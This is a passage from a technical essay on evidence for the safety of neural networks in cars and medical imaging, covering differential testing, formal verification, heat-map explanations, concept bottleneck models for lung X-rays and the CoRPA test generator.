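Differential testing doesn't require anyone to label the images. The original network serves as the test oracle, so a developer can use thousands of hours of ordinary road footage. But the test cannot expose an error that both versions share. If the trained detector and the converted one both miss a man in a dark coat, their outputs agree and the test passes. FetaFix has the same limit, because a perfect repair also restores the original network's mistakes.

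Two versions of a network that agree on every image in a sample may also disagree on other images. If they agree on all of n randomly chosen images, the 95% upper limit on their true rate of disagreement is about 3/n by a standard rule of thumb, or roughly 1 in 1,800 for 5,500 images. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 1,800 a minute, so on this evidence even the ten conversions that changed no labels could disagree with the originals about once a minute. The real rate could be quite different, because road images differ from ImageNet photographs and consecutive frames resemble one another.

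### What a proof about a network covers

Formal verification can cover every input within stated bounds, which no finite set of tests can do. Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a well-known verification method, Reluplex, in 2017 and tried it on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. They proved, for instance, that one network always outputs a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, within a stated range of distances, angles and speeds.

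These networks use the common on-or-off kind of neuron. The verifier calculates whether each neuron's weighted sum can be positive, negative or both within the input bounds. If it can be both, the verifier may have to check the two cases separately. Each combination of cases reduces the network to a set of linear equations and inequalities, and the verifier searches for an input that satisfies them and breaks the property. If no combination allows such an input, the property holds.

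For images, the property is usually about small changes. A verifier might prove that the network will give the same label to a particular photograph of a person as long as no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount. That does not show that the label is right, or that the network would recognise the same person from another angle.

Such a proof applies to a mathematical model of the network, usually with exact arithmetic, but the car runs a converted program that rounds numbers. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that this difference can matter by finding inputs that broke robustness properties a verifier had supposedly proved. In 2025, Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity argued that none of the leading verifiers they knew of could guarantee the behaviour of a deployed network, because its results can depend on the order and precision of operations where it runs. If the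 converter also alters the weights, as in the InceptionV3 case, the proof is about a different network from the one deployed.

One reply is to prove that conversion changes the network's scores very little. Suppose a verifier shows that, for every input within some bounds, the score for "person" exceeds the score for "no person" by at least 0.05. If conversion can change each score by at most 0.02, "person" still leads by at least 0.01 in the converted network, but if it can change each score by 0.03, the lead could disappear. Differential testing can measure only the largest change among the inputs tried, whereas ReluDiff and NeuroDiff, two tools from 2020, can prove a limit on the difference between two similar networks for every input within the bounds. These tools compare models of the networks, though, so rounding on the actual chip must be accounted for separately.

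Another approach is to verify the compiler. The developers of CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, used a proof checker to prove that the instructions it generates behave as the source program specifies. Compilers for neural networks change quickly and support many chips, which makes a full proof hard to maintain. *ProCerDCL* (2026) pursues a weaker, probabilistic guarantee about a compiler's optimisations, using a method that does not require inspecting their internals.

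Researchers can also verify the deployed arithmetic directly. Small devices often store weights as integers of eight bits or fewer, and a verifier can model integer operations exactly. In 2020, Mirco Giacobbe, Thomas Henzinger and Mathias Lechner found that a network could be robust at one bit width and vulnerable at a larger one, so a proof for one version did not apply to another. Exact verification takes a lot of computation, and it relies on the chip and its libraries working as their makers describe. As with the tests that Rajan derived from formal requirements, someone still has to run the compiled program, preferably on the processor the car will use.

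## Robustness and explanation as evidence, 2022 to 2026

A network can give correct answers for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, and about 1% from the other. The networks could identify almost perfectly which system an image came from, and this was a good guide to the diagnosis. One network scored 0.93 on new images from the same two systems but 0.82 on images from a third hospital, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

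As with the pedestrian detector, accuracy on test images supports a safety claim only for similar images, but an explanation of the network's answers might extend the claim to other images. If a developer could show that a cancer detector responds to the tumour and ignores the lettering in the corner of the X-ray, that would give some reason to expect it to work in another hospital. Rajan and her doctoral student Amy Rafferty have studied such explanations since 2022, though mainly for their usefulness to clinicians.

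### Heat maps

The most common explanation for an image is a heat map, which colours the regions that most affected the network's answer. LIME, a popular method, hides random sets of patches and fits a simple formula that predicts the network's score from which patches are still visible. RISE covers the image with many random masks and averages them, giving more weight to masks that left the score high. SHAP calculates how much each patch adds to the score, averaged over the possible orders of uncovering the patches.

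Rafferty, Rudolf Nenutil and Rajan compared these three methods in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification: Helpful or Harmful* (2022), applying them to a network that classifies mammograms as benign or malignant. They compared the maps with each other using statistics such as Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. For a small subset of the mammograms, they also compared the maps with the areas that a radiologist considered important. The maps consistently differed from one another and from the radiologist's assessment, and the researchers concluded that using the methods off the shelf in medicine was not feasible.

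When the radiologist disagrees with a map, the fault could lie in the map or in the network. If a network relies on the lettering, an accurate map will highlight the lettering and the radiologist will rightly object, but the fault is in the network.

Heat maps can also disagree even when they are calculated correctly. Suppose a network gives a scan a cancer score of 0.9 if at least one of two tumours is visible, and 0.1 if both are hidden. Hiding one tumour leaves the score at 0.9, so a method that hides one region at a time would give each tumour an importance of zero. SHAP would give each tumour 0.4, because the first one uncovered adds 0.8, the second adds nothing, and each comes first in half of the possible orders. A doctor who saw only the first heat map would conclude that neither tumour affected the score.

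Researchers call an explanation plausible if it makes sense to an expert, and faithful if it reflects what the model actually computed. A safety case needs faithful explanations, but comparing them with a radiologist's opinion measures plausibility. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a direct test of faithfulness in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned, and found that some widely used explanation methods still produced almost the same saliency map.

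In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice an AI model's errors. They asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with the help of models, some of them deliberately biased. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The biased models lowered this by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with heat maps, a difference that was not statistically significant. A developer therefore cannot assume in a safety case that a doctor with a heat map will catch the model's mistakes.

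### Building the explanation into the model

Rafferty and Rajan's alternative was to make the explanation a step in the calculation, using a concept bottleneck model. In such a model, one network scores the image on a list of concepts that a person would recognise, and a second model receives only those scores and gives the diagnosis. Rafferty and Rajan built one with Rishi Ramaesh of NHS Lothian, the health service in Edinburgh. It sorts X-rays into "cancer" and "healthy", and is described in *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2024).

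They used 1,187 X-rays labelled as showing a lung lesion and the same number of healthy ones, all from a public American dataset that includes the radiologists' reports. A consultant radiologist read 100 reports and highlighted the phrases that would matter in a diagnosis, which gave 28 concepts. A program then searched every report for them, skipping denials such as "no evidence of a mass".

In the first attempt, the highest-scoring concept was correct only 27.3% of the time. Many concepts were rare or nearly identical, such as "nodular opacity" and "nodular opacities". The radiologist therefore grouped them into six that medical students learn to look for: a mass, a nodule, irregularities in three parts of the chest, and "unremarkable" for a healthy scan. The top concept was then correct 97.1% of the time. That figure covers all 2,374 scans, most of which the network had trained on, so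 it probably overstates how often the explanation would be right for a new patient.

The diagnoses also improved. The table shows results on 238 test scans, which readers can work out from the published rates. The second stage here is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read.

| Model | Cancers found (of 119) | False alarms (of 119 healthy scans) |
|---|---|---|
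| Ordinary network, no concepts | 101 | 39 |
| 28 concepts | 98 | 42 |
| Six concepts | 113 | 8 |

The paper appears to swap the labels "precision" and "recall", because every value under "precision" corresponds to a whole number of scans out of 119, the number of cancers. The swap would not affect the overall comparison by F1, an average of the two, which is 0.94 for the six-concept model and 0.78 for the ordinary network.

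The six-concept model's main advantage is that it raises far fewer false alarms, but half of these scans showed cancer, a much higher share than a hospital would normally see. If one scan in a hundred showed cancer, the same error rates would produce about seven false alarms for every cancer found.

Rafferty and colleagues also tried LIME and SHAP on the ordinary network. For one patient with a large mass in the upper right lung, both methods missed the mass and highlighted areas outside the lung. Rafferty and colleagues present this as a failure of the explanations, but the ordinary network made many more errors, so the explanations may have accurately shown what a poor network was relying on.

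CXR-LLaVA, a chatbot for chest X-rays, gave explanations that depended on the wording of the question. It correctly answered no when asked whether anything in a healthy scan indicated lung cancer, but often described nonexistent tumours when asked which features indicated lung cancer. Its written reports included 72.6% of the correct concepts overall and 48.3% for cancerous scans. CXR-LLaVA dates from 2023, so these results are a poor guide to current chatbots.

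### Whether the concepts mean what they appear to mean

The second stage of a concept bottleneck model takes only the concept scores as input, so the explanation is faithful to that stage by design. A doctor who disagrees that there is a mass can lower the mass score and see whether the diagnosis changes.

The first stage is still an ordinary neural network, and it might score "mass" highly because of the lettering. Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues reported this kind of problem in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), where the concepts did not correspond to meaningful parts of the image. But they showed this with heat maps, so their evidence has the weaknesses described above. The scores can also carry hidden information. For example, the difference between scores of 0.91 and 0.93 for "mass" might give the second stage information that has nothing to do with masses. Anita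 Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated such leakage in 2021.

Rafferty and colleagues mainly checked the concepts against the radiologists' reports. This tests whether the concepts are plausible and correct, but doesn't show what in the image produced them. In 2025 they revised the paper as *Leveraging Expert Input for Robust and Explainable AI-Assisted Lung Cancer Detection*, named the model ClinicXAI, and tested it against several standard adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to cause an error. ClinicXAI was significantly more resistant to these attacks than the ordinary network.

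However, a stable diagnosis does not guarantee a stable explanation. Other researchers have made small changes to knee X-rays that altered a model's score for bone spurs but not its grade for the severity of the arthritis. A more direct test of ClinicXAI would be to edit only the mass out of an X-ray. The score for "mass" should then fall, but it should stay high if the tester removes only the lettering instead. According to the University of Edinburgh, Rajan's current projects include one on "causally-guided" and interpretable AI for chest imaging in the NHS, which may lead to such tests.

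The 2024 version of the paper describes explainable AI as a requirement of the European Union's AI Act. This goes further than the Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output but does not prescribe a technique. A developer could comply without evidence that the explanations are faithful.

### CoRPA: using concepts to generate tests

A standard adversarial attack changes pixels without regard to what they show. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *CoRPA*, wanted changes that a radiologist would recognise, such as a missed or mistaken finding. Their radiologist defined 17 concepts covering healthy scans and five conditions: cancer, pneumonia, an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung and pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. The method works as follows:

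1. A program lists the concepts in a patient's report. A patient with pleural effusion might have "effusion" and "fluid".
2. It changes the list at random. It can stay within the same disease, for example by replacing "fluid" with "meniscus sign", the curved upper edge that such fluid often has. Or it can add a concept from a second disease, such as "infection" from pneumonia.
3. It edits the report to match, deleting sentences about the old concepts and inserting sentences from other patients' reports.
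4. An image generator, which the researchers had adapted to chest X-rays, draws a new X-ray from the edited report.

The researchers made four images for each of 3,590 test X-rays and used them to test seven networks of the types that had done best in a recent competition. When the disease stayed the same, a network failed if it changed its diagnosis, which happened for 47.3% of images on average. When the program added a second disease, a network passed only if it ranked the old and new labels as its top two out of six. The networks failed on 88.2% of these images and 80.1% of all the images.

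These figures are hard to interpret. There are 15 possible pairs of labels, so a network that ranked the labels at random would fail 93% of the time. The networks did only slightly better, either because they are fragile or because the generated images do not show the diseases clearly. Rafferty and colleagues could have found out which by also testing the networks on images generated from unedited reports, but they report no such test. If the networks failed about as often on those images, the generator would be the cause.

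The pass rule is also odd for healthy patients, who supplied more than half of the images with an added disease. As the paper describes it, the rule requires "healthy" to be one of the top two labels even after the program has added pneumonia. A network that correctly ranked pneumonia first and "healthy" last would count as fooled.

Rafferty and colleagues stress that the three networks that failed most often under CoRPA were the three most resistant to SimBA, a standard attack, and that two of them were also among the most resistant to two other attacks. They conclude that general attacks can miss clinically important weaknesses. They may well be right, but all seven networks failed on between 76.1% and 82.2% of CoRPA's images, so the ranking rests on small differences. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues found that assessments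 of robustness in this field vary greatly with the dataset used.

CoRPA's list of concepts may prove more useful than its failure rates. A tester who finds that no test image shows a meniscus sign knows exactly what is missing, whereas finding an uncovered neuron does not show which image to try next. Rafferty and colleagues do not propose concepts as a coverage measure, but a list of them could serve much the same purpose as the written requirements in Rajan's avionics work. Their radiologist defined the 17 concepts in less than an hour. Someone testing a pedestrian detector could draw up a similar list that includes dark coats, wheelchairs and people half hidden by vans.

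### The Edinburgh project on governance

In the same years, the University of Edinburgh led a project on what regulators should ask for. It was one of seven "nodes" in the British research programme Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS), and each node received just over £3 million. The university described the project's aim as a new framework for the certification, assurance and legality of autonomous systems, and pointed out that existing rules assume a person is in charge and can step in if necessary. Medical AI usually relies on the same assumption, which is one reason to find out whether explanations help doctors catch errors.

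The TAS Governance Node planned to develop tools to help regulators and developers manage evidence about how systems fail, as well as whether they work correctly. It also planned to follow its partners' systems through entire regulatory processes. The partners included the Civil Aviation Authority's innovation hub and the safety consultancy Adelard.

Neither account of the node lists Rajan as a member, but she and five co-authors presented "Challenges in Explaining Brain Tumor Detection" at the wider programme's 2023 symposium, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Peer-Reviewed Publications*. Her co-authors included Rafferty and the neurosurgeon Paul Brennan.

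### The 2026 theme issue

Rajan and Desmond Higham edited an issue of *Philosophical Transactions A* titled "Safe, secure and robust AI for safety-critical systems". In his blog post about the issue, Higham distinguishes safety (meeting functional requirements) from security against disturbance and robustness to change.

His example of a security failure is a handwritten note that reads "a robot may not injure a human being". After he and his colleagues altered some pixels, the note looked the same to a person, but an AI system read "not" as "now". The networks in Zech's study had a robustness problem instead, because nobody had tampered with the images from the third hospital.

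CoRPA is harder to classify. Rafferty and colleagues call it an attack, which suggests security, but a patient can have both pleural effusion and pneumonia without anyone interfering. A network that misses one of them has failed at its task, which is a matter of safety under Higham's definition. The definitions also overlap. A converter's accidental change to a network's weights could count as an inadvertent disturbance or a change in the surroundings. A developer would do better to state in the safety case exactly which changes the tests covered than to claim that the system is "robust".

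The issue covers autonomous driving, weather forecasting, chest X-rays and age verification, and includes theoretical work on limits that apply to any AI system. Its contributors give their own views, not Rajan's. The mathematician Tamara Kolda, for instance, warns that "we can never have all the data", and technologists at Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, argue that developers should make users' safety central to design.

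Higham's post does not discuss particular safety standards or how much testing is enough. He cites the Leiden Declaration, in which mathematicians warn that AI can produce wrong arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs. A proof checker, like the one CompCert's developers used, mostly solves this problem by verifying every step, but a person still has to decide whether the proved statement is the one that matters for safety.
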